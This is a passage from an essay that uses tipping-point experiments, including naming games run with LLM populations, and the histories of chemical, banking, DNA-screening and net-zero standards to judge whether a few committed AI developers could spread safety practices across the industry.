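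In simulations of groups of 20 to 100,000 people, group size had little effect on the predicted tipping point, but it did affect how reliable the prediction was. With 24 people and about as many rounds as the real games had, a successful minority could be anywhere from 20 to 30 per cent of the group. A group of 20 can have four committed members or five, so it can't test a share between 20 and 25 per cent. The result also depended on the number of rounds. The real games lasted 45 rounds on average. In a simulated population of 1,000, even when half the members were committed, they had not won over everyone else after 20 rounds.

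Centola and colleagues also varied how much players valued each name. A committed minority could still overturn the old name when it was worth twice as much to players as the new one. A minority of under 10 per cent was enough when the new name was worth twice as much. They warned that the 25 per cent threshold would differ in other settings.

### Norms that have stopped serving the group

With most safety practices, unlike names, one option is better than the other. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups whose members gradually came to prefer a new norm but would lose money by moving first. The researchers planted no committed minority, so any change had to start with the players.

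The 1,020 participants, students at the University of California, San Diego, played in 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each period the computer paired them at random and each player chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and every group settled on it. Then one player after another began to earn more from green, until all of them did. Everyone knew this would happen and how fast. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in the group were choosing the other colour, so the first players to switch paid the most.

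Andreoni and colleagues calculated the share of the group that must have switched before a player gains by following, even if that player expects to influence nobody. If *b* is the extra payment for choosing the preferred colour and *p* is the largest possible penalty, then

tipping point = 0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*.

If green is hardly better than blue, players wait until almost half the group has switched to green. A larger benefit from green or a smaller penalty lowers the tipping point. It is 43 per cent when the benefit is 14 per cent of the penalty, and 30 per cent when the benefit is 40 per cent of the penalty. The researchers chose the payments to produce the tipping points they wanted, and ran six groups in each condition.

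| Condition | Tipping point | Groups that switched to green, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 |
| Players set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 |
| One poll of players' preferences | 43% | 5 |
| Information about preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 |
| Reward for the earliest movers | 43% | 3 |
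| Faster information about others' choices | 43% | 1 |

In all, 26 of the 54 groups failed to abandon blue. The researchers' model included some players who expected their own example to speed up the change, and it predicted that groups would switch if the tipping point was below about 35 per cent. This prediction was correct for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions. The model also correctly predicted which of the ten groups in the naming experiment would tip.

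Players who could set the penalty themselves raised it as the game went on, often just after paying a large one. Andreoni and colleagues concluded that the players were trying to avoid the costs of a transition, and so kept a norm that was bad for all of them.

Among the interventions that did not change the payments, the two most successful gave everyone the same evidence that the others wanted to change. Faster information about behaviour instead showed would-be pioneers sooner that most people were still choosing blue, and fewer of them tried to start a change. Rewarding the earliest movers produced pioneers in every group, but half the groups still did not tip because the reward gave nothing to the slightly less willing people who had to move next.

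Even in groups where the change succeeded, most early movers would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout. Early movers tended to tolerate risk and dislike conforming.

### Populations of language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a version of the naming game in which every player in a population was a copy of the same large language model. In most of the tipping tests, 24 copies played in random pairs. In each round, both players picked one of two letters, gaining 100 points each if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each copy had a memory of its last five rounds. Once a population had agreed on a letter, the researchers added copies that always picked the other one.

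The critical mass ranged from 2 per cent (one agent out of 48) in a population of Meta's Llama 3 to 67 per cent in a population of the older Llama 2. A population of Llama 3.1 switched from one letter to the other without any committed agents. The result also depended on which letter the population started with. Populations leaned towards one of the two letters even when a single agent with an empty memory showed no preference, and the favoured letter was harder to dislodge.

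Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg suggested that the models might recognise the game from their training data and reproduce the outcome they had read about. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that a model doing this would keep to the established letter, since that is the textbook strategy once everyone agrees. In the experiments, however, minorities overturned it. When asked whom they were playing against, all the models assumed a single opponent, not a population.

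That is a good answer to the objection that the agents were merely reciting, but their behavior is still not a guide to how companies behave, and Flint Ashery and colleagues did not present them as substitutes for people. The experiment is useful here because the critical mass went from almost nothing to two thirds even though the rules barely changed. In a follow-up, *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that the critical mass varied with the model, the pair of conventions and the population size, and could differ greatly between runs in small populations.

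### When the good act is costly

Players in these games had no reason to free ride. In the naming game, a player who expects everyone to type "Mary" earns most by typing it too. *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2015) compared a tipping game with a prisoners' dilemma, in which the group earns most if everyone contributes but each player earns more by holding back.

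The experiment involved 300 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of five. In each round, a player either contributed to a shared benefit or kept their contribution. The table gives a player's payoff in tokens, each worth 10 euro cents. In the tipping games, non-contributors received 5 tokens however many others contributed, which removed the gain from free riding.

| Other players who contribute | Dilemma: contribute | Dilemma: hold back | Cheap tipping game: contribute | Costly tipping game: contribute | Either tipping game: hold back |
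|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 13 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

In the dilemma, a player always earns 3 tokens more by not contributing. In the cheap tipping game, contributing benefits a player once two others do. The costly version charges each contributor 2 extra tokens, so contributing benefits a player only once three others do, and the best result the group can sustain falls from 10 tokens each to 8.

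Before each of four phases, the groups voted on which game to play for the next five rounds, and everyone saw how each member had voted. When the alternative to the dilemma was the cheap tipping game, 11 of 20 groups chose it immediately and the other nine chose it at the next vote. When the alternative was the costly tipping game, all 20 groups began with the dilemma, and ten never left it. They were hoping to earn 10 tokens each but earned far less.

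In that second treatment, 62 per cent of players in the dilemma contributed in the first round, but only 5 per cent of those still in it did so in the twentieth. Some of the final drop may have occurred because players knew the game was about to end, but the average contribution rate had already fallen from 39 per cent in the first phase to 10 per cent in the last. Every group that voted for a tipping game, cheap or costly, reached full contribution.

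Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups were less likely to leave the dilemma if they had moderate success in it. Players switched their votes after a particularly bad phase, while those whose groups had cooperated a little better stayed and earned less overall. Many blamed the other players instead of the rules. One participant who had played only the dilemma recommended it to future players and wished them a more cooperative group.

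### Why contributions fall

In such games, how much most people give depends on what others give. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, asked participants how much they would contribute at each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. About half were conditional cooperators, who would give more if the others did. About a third would give nothing whatever the others gave.

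A few free riders can lower contributions across a group of conditional cooperators. Suppose four people each match the average of what the others gave in the last round, while a fifth gives nothing. If the four start by giving 10 tokens, each sees the others give an average of 7.5 and matches it. In the following rounds they give 5.6 and then 4.2, and eventually almost nothing. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) found in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods Experiments* that many people want to give slightly less than others do, so contributions can decline even without outright free riders.

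A committed contributor raises contributions in such a group without tipping it. If one of the four matchers always gives 10 tokens instead, the three remaining matchers settle at 5 each. With two committed contributors, the two remaining matchers settle at about 6.7. The free rider gives nothing in either case, and the committed members give up tokens for everyone else's benefit.

### Agreements that need a minimum number of members

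Groups can protect conditional cooperators by agreeing that nobody has to contribute until enough members have signed. In the Magdeburg dilemma, the minimum viable coalition is three of the five players. An agreement that took effect with three signatures would give each signer 6 tokens instead of 5, but the two players who didn't sign would get 11 each. Each player would therefore rather be one of the two who don't sign.

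Requiring all five signatures removes that temptation. Everyone gets 10 if the agreement takes effect and 5 if it does not, so a player who signs loses nothing if others refuse. But any one player can block the agreement.

People seem to dislike partial coalitions, even ones that would leave their members better off. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) let players form an organisation that would punish members who failed to contribute. Those who joined could still call it off after seeing who had stayed out. Players often formed organisations, and contributions rose when they did, but they were generally unwilling to go ahead if others could free-ride. Standard theory predicted that they would accept a partial organisation whenever it left members better off. A minimum viable coalition calculated from payoffs may therefore be too small in practice,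 at least if executives resent free riders as much as these players did.

Upadhyay (2025) found that letting players form coalitions before contributing also raised contributions. The coalition stage worked by letting players sort themselves according to how much they cared about the worst-off player. This approach seems less promising for a small industry, where the companies that stay out of the coalition might be the ones whose participation matters most.

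### From a quarter of a group to two companies

The argument for two companies runs as follows:

1. In the laboratory, a committed minority of about 25 per cent overturned an established convention.
2. Frontier developers take up safety practices in the way those groups took up names.
3. Two companies are 33 per cent of six or 29 per cent of seven.
4. So two committed companies would bring over the rest.

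The experiment supports the first step. The arithmetic in the third step is correct, but the result depends on which companies are counted. Two of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* would be 22 per cent, which falls between the largest minority that failed in the experiment and the smallest that succeeded. The second step is doubtful because it assumes that five features of the experiment carry over to AI developers.

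Nobody in the naming game had a stake in the old name, but a developer that delays a profitable model gives up money, and its rivals may gain from the delay. In the Magdeburg dilemma, holding back pays more than contributing, however many players are committed to contributing. If two players always contribute, each of the others gets 6 tokens by joining them and 9 by holding back. With four committed players, the fifth gets 10 by joining and 13 by holding back. For a costly practice that firms can omit without penalty, this objection defeats the argument from the naming game.

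Some practices, such as a common format for reporting test results, are much closer to the naming game. For these, the reliability of the 25 per cent figure depends on the other four assumptions.

The players in the experiment all had equal influence, but frontier developers do not. One influential company might be enough to establish a reporting format, while three minor ones might fail.

Random pairing is a less obvious problem. The 25 per cent minority succeeded because players saw one partner at a time and some met unusually many confederates. A developer can look at all its rivals' published reports at once. If two out of seven companies use a new format, each of the other five sees two rivals using it and four using the old one, so a company that follows the majority keeps the old format. Three committed companies would produce a tie, and four a majority. The simulations also suggest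 that a larger minority would be needed, since the critical mass rose to 40 per cent when people remembered 100 observations. The average game also lasted 45 rounds, which would take 45 years if companies reconsidered their format once a year.

Some evidence suggests that smaller groups are more likely to abandon an old norm. Half of the smaller groups run by Andreoni and colleagues did so, compared with none of the baseline groups, perhaps because each person's choice had more influence. But the smaller groups also took longer to change and had the lowest average earnings of any condition.

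Players in the laboratory saw what their partner did, while developers mostly see only what their rivals publish. Greater visibility would not necessarily help, because a public tracker of AI safety practices that began when hardly any developers complied could discourage pioneers, as faster information did in the experiment with blue and green.

Finally, the confederates never wavered, and they all switched at the same moment. In a group of 24 with six confederates, a confederate would at first meet a partner using the old name in 78 per cent of rounds. An ordinary player would lose 10 cents each time, but the confederates were following the researchers' instructions. The pioneers in the experiment with blue and green bore their own losses, and in the baseline condition they never got a group to switch. Companies are more like those pioneers, and four companies have already weakened or voided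 their pause commitments.

### If leaving out a practice carries a penalty

A costly safety practice need not remain a social dilemma, because penalties for omitting it can create a tipping point. In the six-firm example, the penalty for not adopting rose with each adopter. In the Magdeburg tipping games, non-contributors lost what they gained from the others. The groups that voted for a tipping game did not need a committed minority, since their public votes showed who was likely to contribute.

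Barrett and Dannenberg gave an example from shipping. Tankers used to flush oily ballast water into the sea, and for more than fifty years governments tried to limit the discharges directly. That approach was cheaper in theory but hard to monitor. In the 1970s they turned to a standard that required equipment to keep oil and ballast water apart. The equipment cost more, but ports could refuse entry to tankers without it. As more ports did so, old tankers became less useful to their owners. Virtually all oil tankers now comply.

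A large buyer of AI services could do what those ports did by refusing models that lack a particular outside test. Two committed developers might then be enough, though not because of the laboratory's 25 per cent figure. In the tipping game where contributing cost less, two committed players out of five (40 per cent) would give the others reason to contribute. In the game where it cost more, it would take three (60 per cent). The penalty was the same in both games, and the difference came entirely from the cost of contributing. For AI companies, too, the number needed would depend on what the practice costs and how heavily outsiders punish companies that omit it.

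A penalty also does not guarantee that companies will settle on the better outcome. In another treatment, Barrett and Dannenberg made 20 groups play the costly tipping game without a vote beforehand. Five failed to coordinate, and none of those five chose the game again when they later had the option. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) gives a similar warning, based on theory and experiments, about using trade to enforce cooperation. At best, linking trade to cooperation creates a coordination game whose result is hard to predict, and in the laboratory it sometimes left players worse off.

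Someone also has to set the penalty, and the people subject to it are poorly suited to doing so. Half the groups in Magdeburg never voted for the costly tipping game, although it would almost certainly have paid them more. The Californian players who set their own penalties used them to protect the old norm. Investors and customers could likewise protect the existing norm among AI companies by punishing any developer that delays a release. Two committed companies would then bear the penalty, while the others would have good reason to continue as before.

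## Industry standards that spread: chemicals, project finance and DNA synthesis

Three industries have long records of how voluntary standards spread among companies with money at stake. Chemical manufacturers adopted a code called Responsible Care, banks adopted the Equator Principles for loans to large construction projects, and makers of synthetic DNA agreed to check their orders for dangerous sequences. In each industry the founding members had more than a quarter of the business from the start, enough to tip the laboratory naming game. All three standards gained members, but most firms never joined.

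### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so a careful company could do little to win back trust on its own.

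The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's leading American trade body, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. King and Lenox counted 130 participating chemical companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996, out of roughly 1,500 in the industry. The association's members were mostly large companies and produced more than half of the industry's output. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop reported that the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions by 2000.

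The American programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to organise certain activities but left the results up to them. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it set its own target and could comply by using less office paper. Each year it assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the report. One board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for breaking the codes, and antitrust law limited the penalties it could impose.

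King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxic Release Inventory, in which American factories report their emissions to the government. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous a small spill would be, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. For each sector and year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, then scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

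Members improved their scores more slowly than non-members of similar size, visibility and starting emissions. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but this comparison relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox concluded that the programme had probably not sped up its members' progress, and were cautious about saying that it had slowed them down.

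Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half. After 1990 non-members began to improve faster, while members kept to their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggested that Responsible Care may have turned public attention towards companies outside it. If so, companies did face pressure for staying out, but they responded by cutting emissions instead of joining. Another explanation is that members reported their emissions more fully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than comparable companies.

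### Adverse selection

Responsible Care's members also polluted more than was normal for their sectors. Economists would expect this from adverse selection, in which a group that cannot keep out poor performers attracts them because they gain most from its good name. A related problem, moral hazard, arises when a company makes less effort once membership eases the pressure on it.

An invented example shows how adverse selection can destroy a standard. Suppose an industry has five careful companies and five careless ones. If the public could see how each company behaved, a careful company's reputation would be worth 8 and a careless one's would be worth 2. But the public sees only which companies have joined the standard, so every member gets the members' average and every non-member gets 2. A careful member spends 4 to follow the standard properly, while a careless member spends 1 on paperwork.

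| Careless companies that have joined | Members' average reputation | Net gain to a careful member | Net gain to a careless member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | n/a |
| 1 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Any company can get 2 by staying out. Every careless company therefore wants to join, and once three have joined, the careful ones do better by leaving. Each careful company that leaves lowers the average further, until membership is worthless to the careless companies too, so a growing membership can be a sign of trouble. An audit could prevent this if it raised a careless company's cost of joining from 1 to more than 5, because then even the first careless company to join would gain nothing.

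King and Lenox found no sign of such unravelling, since dirty companies were not rushing to join after 1990 and clean ones were not leaving. Their evidence that poor performers joined for cover is also weaker than it first appears, because the code applied to everyone in an existing trade association, and many of the 1990 members had presumably joined before the code existed. The data do show that a demanding-sounding code can cover a group of below-average performers for years without forcing them to catch up.

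Membership can also protect a careless company in court. Wildeford argued that when a precaution is common, companies that skip it are exposed to claims of negligence. But King and Lenox pointed out that a company can use its membership to show that it followed accepted practice. If a court looked only at whether the company had signed, that defense would work even if the company had not taken the precautions.

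The association later tightened the programme. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Basta, writing in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, called the programme's shift to compulsory compliance and audits "remarkable". The changes addressed the weakness King and Lenox had identified, but they do not by themselves show that emissions fell faster. Lenox told the Duke newspaper that the industry's progress had come mainly from public pressure and more efficient production.

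King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use outsiders to check compliance. The American nuclear industry had both outside pressure and outside checks. Its association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The association also had fewer members than its chemical counterpart, and regulation limited competition between them.

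### The Equator Principles

Banks use project finance to pay for large investments such as dams, and recover their money from what the finished project earns. A bank may therefore lose heavily if protesters stop the project. In the years before 2003, campaign groups repeatedly attacked banks for financing destructive projects. For example, when the World Bank withdrew from the Three Gorges Dam in China, private banks replaced it and became the campaigners' targets.

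*Self-regulation in sustainable finance* (Contreras, Bos and Kleimeier, 2019) counts eight banks, including Barclays and Citigroup, that announced the Equator Principles on 4 June 2003. By another count there were ten, with about 30 per cent of the world market for shared project loans. A year later 15 more banks had joined, and the 25 signatories had about 75 per cent of the market.

The Principles sort projects by the harm they could do. For the two riskier categories, the bank must assess the environmental and social effects, and it must not lend if the borrower will not or cannot comply. Projects in countries with stronger legal systems have to follow local law. For countries with weaker laws, the founders relied on the performance standards of the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, and on the Group's guidelines for health,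 safety and the environment. Using existing standards instead of negotiating new technical rules probably made it much easier for the banks to agree.

Contreras and colleagues traced adoption among lead arrangers, the banks that organise a loan, investigate the borrower and monitor the project.

| Year | New adopters | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 14 | 14 |
| 2004 | 4 | 18 |
| 2005 | 4 | 22 |
| 2006 | 6 | 28 |
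| 2007 | 7 | 35 |
| 2008 | 5 | 40 |
| 2009 | 7 | 47 |
| 2010 | 3 | 50 |
| 2011 | 4 | 54 |
| 2012 | 1 | 55 |
| 2013 | 4 | 59 |
| 2014 | 1 | 60 |

In a cascade, adoption should speed up as members accumulate. Here the largest group joined first, and adoption slowed after 2009. The table leaves out 17 adopters that did not lead shared loans. FIDH's *Private banks* gives a total of 117 adopting institutions of all kinds in 37 countries by March 2021.

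Shared loans gave adopters a reason to recruit their partners. When an adopter and a non-adopter organise a loan together, the adopter has to carry out the assessment, but if both have adopted, they can split the work. By working on a shared loan, a non-adopter also learns how the assessments are done, which makes adopting easier. Contreras and colleagues mention that China Development Bank began briefings on the Principles after working more closely with Barclays. In the terms of Heal and Kunreuther's model, each adopter lowers the cost of adopting for the banks it works with.

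Contreras and colleagues measured this effect using 18,729 yearly pairings of banks that had organised loans together between 2003 and 2014. They calculated how much of one bank's business involved the other, and tested whether a bank was more likely to adopt if its partner had. Banks under the greatest pressure from adopting partners were 33 per cent more likely to adopt than those under the least. For a bank with an average relationship, the partner's adoption made little difference.

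Banks that often work together may also resemble each other, which is Manski's reflection problem again. The study reduces this problem by comparing ties to adopters with ties to non-adopters and by using the previous year's relationships. But it cannot rule out that adopters chose partners already inclined to adopt.

Many banks also escaped this pressure. Loans had more than two lead arrangers on average, but at least half had only one, so a bank could arrange loans for years without working with an adopter.

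Public campaigns had a stronger effect, at least on smaller banks. BankTrack, a network of campaign groups, published a list of projects it called "dodgy deals". A bank of average market share that had financed a listed project was about 67 per cent more likely to adopt the following year. The effect was weaker for larger banks and, on the study's estimates, disappeared at about 1.6 per cent of the market, although large banks were more likely to adopt in general. Contreras and colleagues had expected the list to have a stronger effect on large banks, because the public pays more attention to campaigns against well-known banks.

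There is little evidence that the Principles changed lending. In 2019, Contreras and colleagues knew of no research showing whether the Principles had advanced sustainable development. In their data, adopters were more than twice as likely as non-adopters to have recently financed a controversial project, although they also organised about twice as many loans. *Banking on Sustainability?*, a report hosted by BankTrack, credited the Principles with reforms at some banks but concluded that the Principles could not substitute for effective national laws.

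Adopting the Principles may have lowered the price of loans. Amiram, Gavious and colleagues, in *The Economic Consequences of Firms' Commitment to ESG Practices*, found that the largest American banks to adopt them charged lower margins on commercial loans. Borrowers therefore had some reason to choose an adopter, particularly where banks competed hard. But lower margins do not show that the funded projects did less damage. Adopters tended to work with one another, but 701 of the 761 lead arrangers in the study by Contreras and colleagues had not adopted the Principles by 2014.

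### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories routinely order DNA from companies that build it to a written sequence. Some sequences come from dangerous viruses, and in 2006 a *Guardian* reporter had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat. The discussion that followed led five companies to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) from EBRC, an American engineering biology consortium. Members check each sequence against a list of dangerous ones and check who is ordering it.

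The IGSC's five founders put their share of world capacity at about 80 per cent in *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. The consortium had 23 members by 2022. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* gives a more recent count of 36, with about 80 per cent of the global market. Membership rose sevenfold while the share stayed about the same. These are rough estimates, one of capacity and the other of sales, but they give no sign that the consortium was bringing in the rest of the industry.

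Companies outside the consortium can also follow its protocol, and some do screen orders. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) inferred from the consortium's market share that about one order in five goes unscreened. That estimate would be too high if many outside companies screen. Missed dangerous orders at member companies would make it too low. Members must show they can screen when they join, but according to EBRC they did not have to pass another test later.

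In *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), the Institute for Progress, a think tank that campaigns for compulsory screening, examined why so many companies do not screen. Checking sequences is cheap, and free software can do it. Checking customers takes longer, because somebody has to look up their publications, employers and any sanctions against them. In one study, this cost $14.04 per customer when a person did it and $1.18 with help from AI.

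Even the higher figure seems small compared with the harm that screening is meant to prevent, but the company pays it and the public gets nearly all the benefit. Nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, and without good records investigators might not be able to trace one to the DNA's supplier. As DNA becomes cheaper and profit margins thinner, companies that screen also lose more business to those that do not. The Magdeburg experiment had the same free-riding problem, and in both cases committed contributors did not remove it.

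Tests suggest that the gaps are real. IFP reported that a supplier sent a short fragment of the Ebola genome to its writers' shared office without asking any questions. A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Other researchers disputed its methods. IFP said that several studies carried out with industry and government supported the general conclusion, but those studies are unpublished, so outsiders cannot check them.

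### The rules on DNA screening in 2026

Governments relied on voluntary screening for about fifteen years. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework requiring researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy from companies that screened. An executive order of May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency.

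The replacement came on 5 November 2026. Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan summarised it in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also test suppliers, which largely vouched for themselves under the earlier framework. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

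Companies and laboratories without federal money remain free to buy elsewhere. In a Chinese newspaper report on the policy (王, 2026), Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hoped that it would lead suppliers to screen all their customers. That is plausible for suppliers with some federally funded customers, since they have to maintain a screening system anyway, but suppliers with none have little reason to pay for one. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money to carry it out.

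Congress is considering bills that would close the gap. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes one from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require every company selling to American customers to do screening, backed by audits and adversarial tests. The European Union, the United Kingdom and New Zealand have also proposed or announced plans for requirements. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but no country has to adopt it, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*.

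Many of the companies that already screen want a law requiring it. NTI reported that major American suppliers had endorsed legislation covering the whole national market because it would impose the same costs on their competitors. A voluntary standard can lead the companies that follow it to support regulation, even when the last firms don't adopt it.

### Market share and the number of firms

How far a standard has spread depends heavily on what one counts.

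| Standard | Members | Share of firms | Share of business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1996 | 160 of about 1,500 companies | 11% | More than half of output |
| Equator Principles | 60 of 761 lead arrangers in 2014 | 8% | About 75% of the market in 2004 |
| DNA screening, recent count | 36 of about 200 suppliers | At most 18% | About 80% |

All three standards covered more than 25 per cent of their industry's business at or near the start, but none has been adopted by 25 per cent of firms. The DNA synthesis case is the strongest evidence of the three against a general rule that commitments tip once a quarter of the group has joined. Companies with about four fifths of the market committed in 2009, and the uncommitted share was no smaller well over a decade later.

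Which measure matters depends on how the harm arises. Market share is the better guide for emissions, because if companies with half of an industry's plants cut theirs by a third, total emissions fall noticeably whatever the others do. DNA screening is different because somebody who wants a dangerous sequence can look for a supplier that does not screen.

Suppose such a buyer tries three suppliers at random, and those that screen never make mistakes. If half of all suppliers screen, the buyer has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one that does not. If 80 per cent screen, the chance is still 49 per cent. But if the first refusal leads to a police investigation and ends the search, the chance falls to 50 per cent if half of all suppliers screen, and to 20 per cent if 80 per cent do.

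IFP reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, which also accounted for people deterred from ordering at all. Raising coverage from 10 to 20 per cent of suppliers added almost no protection, but protection improved rapidly above 50 or 60 per cent. IFP set a target of 80 per cent of companies, which is very different from the 80 per cent of the market that the consortium already has. The model's threshold marks where screening starts to work, but it is not a tipping point, because reaching it would give the remaining suppliers no new reason to join.

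IFP argued against publishing a list of suppliers that screen, because it would show malicious buyers which ones to avoid. But honest customers need such a list to reward careful suppliers, so publishing it can help the standard spread while making it less effective.

Both measures matter for AI developers. A few companies with most of the customers could make everyday use of AI safer by adopting a practice, but someone who wants help with a weapon could still turn to a capable model whose developer has not adopted it.

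### What moved the late adopters

Companies that joined these standards late did so mainly because their partners wanted them to, they feared regulation, and they shared a reputation with the rest of their industry.

Pressure from partners is the easiest to observe. Banks faced it when they organised loans with adopters. DNA suppliers face it from researchers who must meet the terms of their grants. IFP spoke to a German supplier that began using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American federal funding. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that access to the American market could spread screening abroad in this way without a treaty. Responsible Care had a weaker version, since its codes called for members to check the environmental practices of their suppliers and customers.

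This pressure is mostly missing among frontier developers. They compete for customers and seldom work together on projects, so one company's safety testing does little to reduce another's costs. Large customers could require a safety practice, as ports did with oil tankers. But the Pentagon did the opposite when it dropped Anthropic for refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model.

Companies in all three industries feared regulation. Basta noted the argument that Responsible Care began as an attempt to "head off an avalanche of regulation". Contreras and colleagues listed the same motive among the reasons for adopters to recruit other banks. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, DNA companies began to explore screening partly to ensure that any government requirements would be well reasoned. The threat of regulation seems to have the most effect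 on companies that expect it soon. It had little effect on the DNA suppliers that stayed out while governments issued only guidance.

State laws on safety frameworks show that AI developers face this pressure. It gives them a reason to adopt practices that lawmakers are likely to demand, such as publishing policies and reporting incidents, but much less reason to adopt a pause, which no state has required. Some AI executives have also supported rules for a neighbouring industry. OpenAI's Sam Altman signed the June 2026 appeal for compulsory DNA screening, as reported in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

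Shared reputation was most important in chemicals. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations imposed environmental codes in industries that the public regarded as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. Lenox (2004) observed in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Careful companies therefore have a reason to recruit careless ones, which also have a reason to join because membership can hide their poor practices.

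Frontier AI developers only partly share a reputation, because there are few of them, their products have well-known names, and outside reviewers grade them separately. A company can therefore gain or lose trust through its own conduct more easily than a chemical manufacturer could in 1989. This gives a careful developer less need to persuade its rivals to join a standard, and makes it harder for a careless one to hide behind the industry's reputation. A serious accident could still damage trust in every developer, as Bhopal did for chemical companies that had no connection with the plant.

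## The collapse of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance's members held 41 per cent of the world's banking assets in October 2024, but a year later the alliance had closed. Responsible Care, the Equator Principles and the gene synthesis consortium never won over most of their industries, but none of them collapsed.

UNEP FI, the finance initiative of the United Nations Environment Programme, launched the alliance on 21 April 2021 with 43 banks. By July it had 53 members with almost a quarter of the world's banking assets (UNEP FI, 2021). By October 2024 it had 144 banks in 44 countries, with assets of $74 trillion, according to Sustainability Online's *Withdrawal of banks from climate alliances risks eroding public trust*.

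### What members promised

Alliance members promised to align their financed emissions (those of the companies they lend to or invest in) with net zero by 2050. Net zero means the world removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. Within 18 months of joining, a bank had to set targets for 2030 and 2050, starting with the most polluting sectors it financed. Within 36 months, its targets had to cover all or most of nine sectors, including coal, cement, and oil and gas. It also had to publish its emissions every year.

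*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) describes the alliance as perhaps the strictest climate initiative for banks and notes that an outside body had to validate the targets within four years. A bank that failed to report its progress could lose its membership. It was unclear whether a bank that reported honestly but missed its targets would face any sanction.

The largest members had already used the threat of leaving to influence the rules. In 2022 some American banks threatened to quit over strict targets for phasing out coal, oil and gas set by the UN campaign that accredited the alliance's pledges. BusinessWorld's *Exodus by big Wall Street banks from top climate group worries advocates* reports that the alliance tailored its rules several times to keep large banks, most recently in 2024. Patrick McCully of the campaign group Reclaim Finance said European banks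 complained that American members would not allow stronger guidelines.

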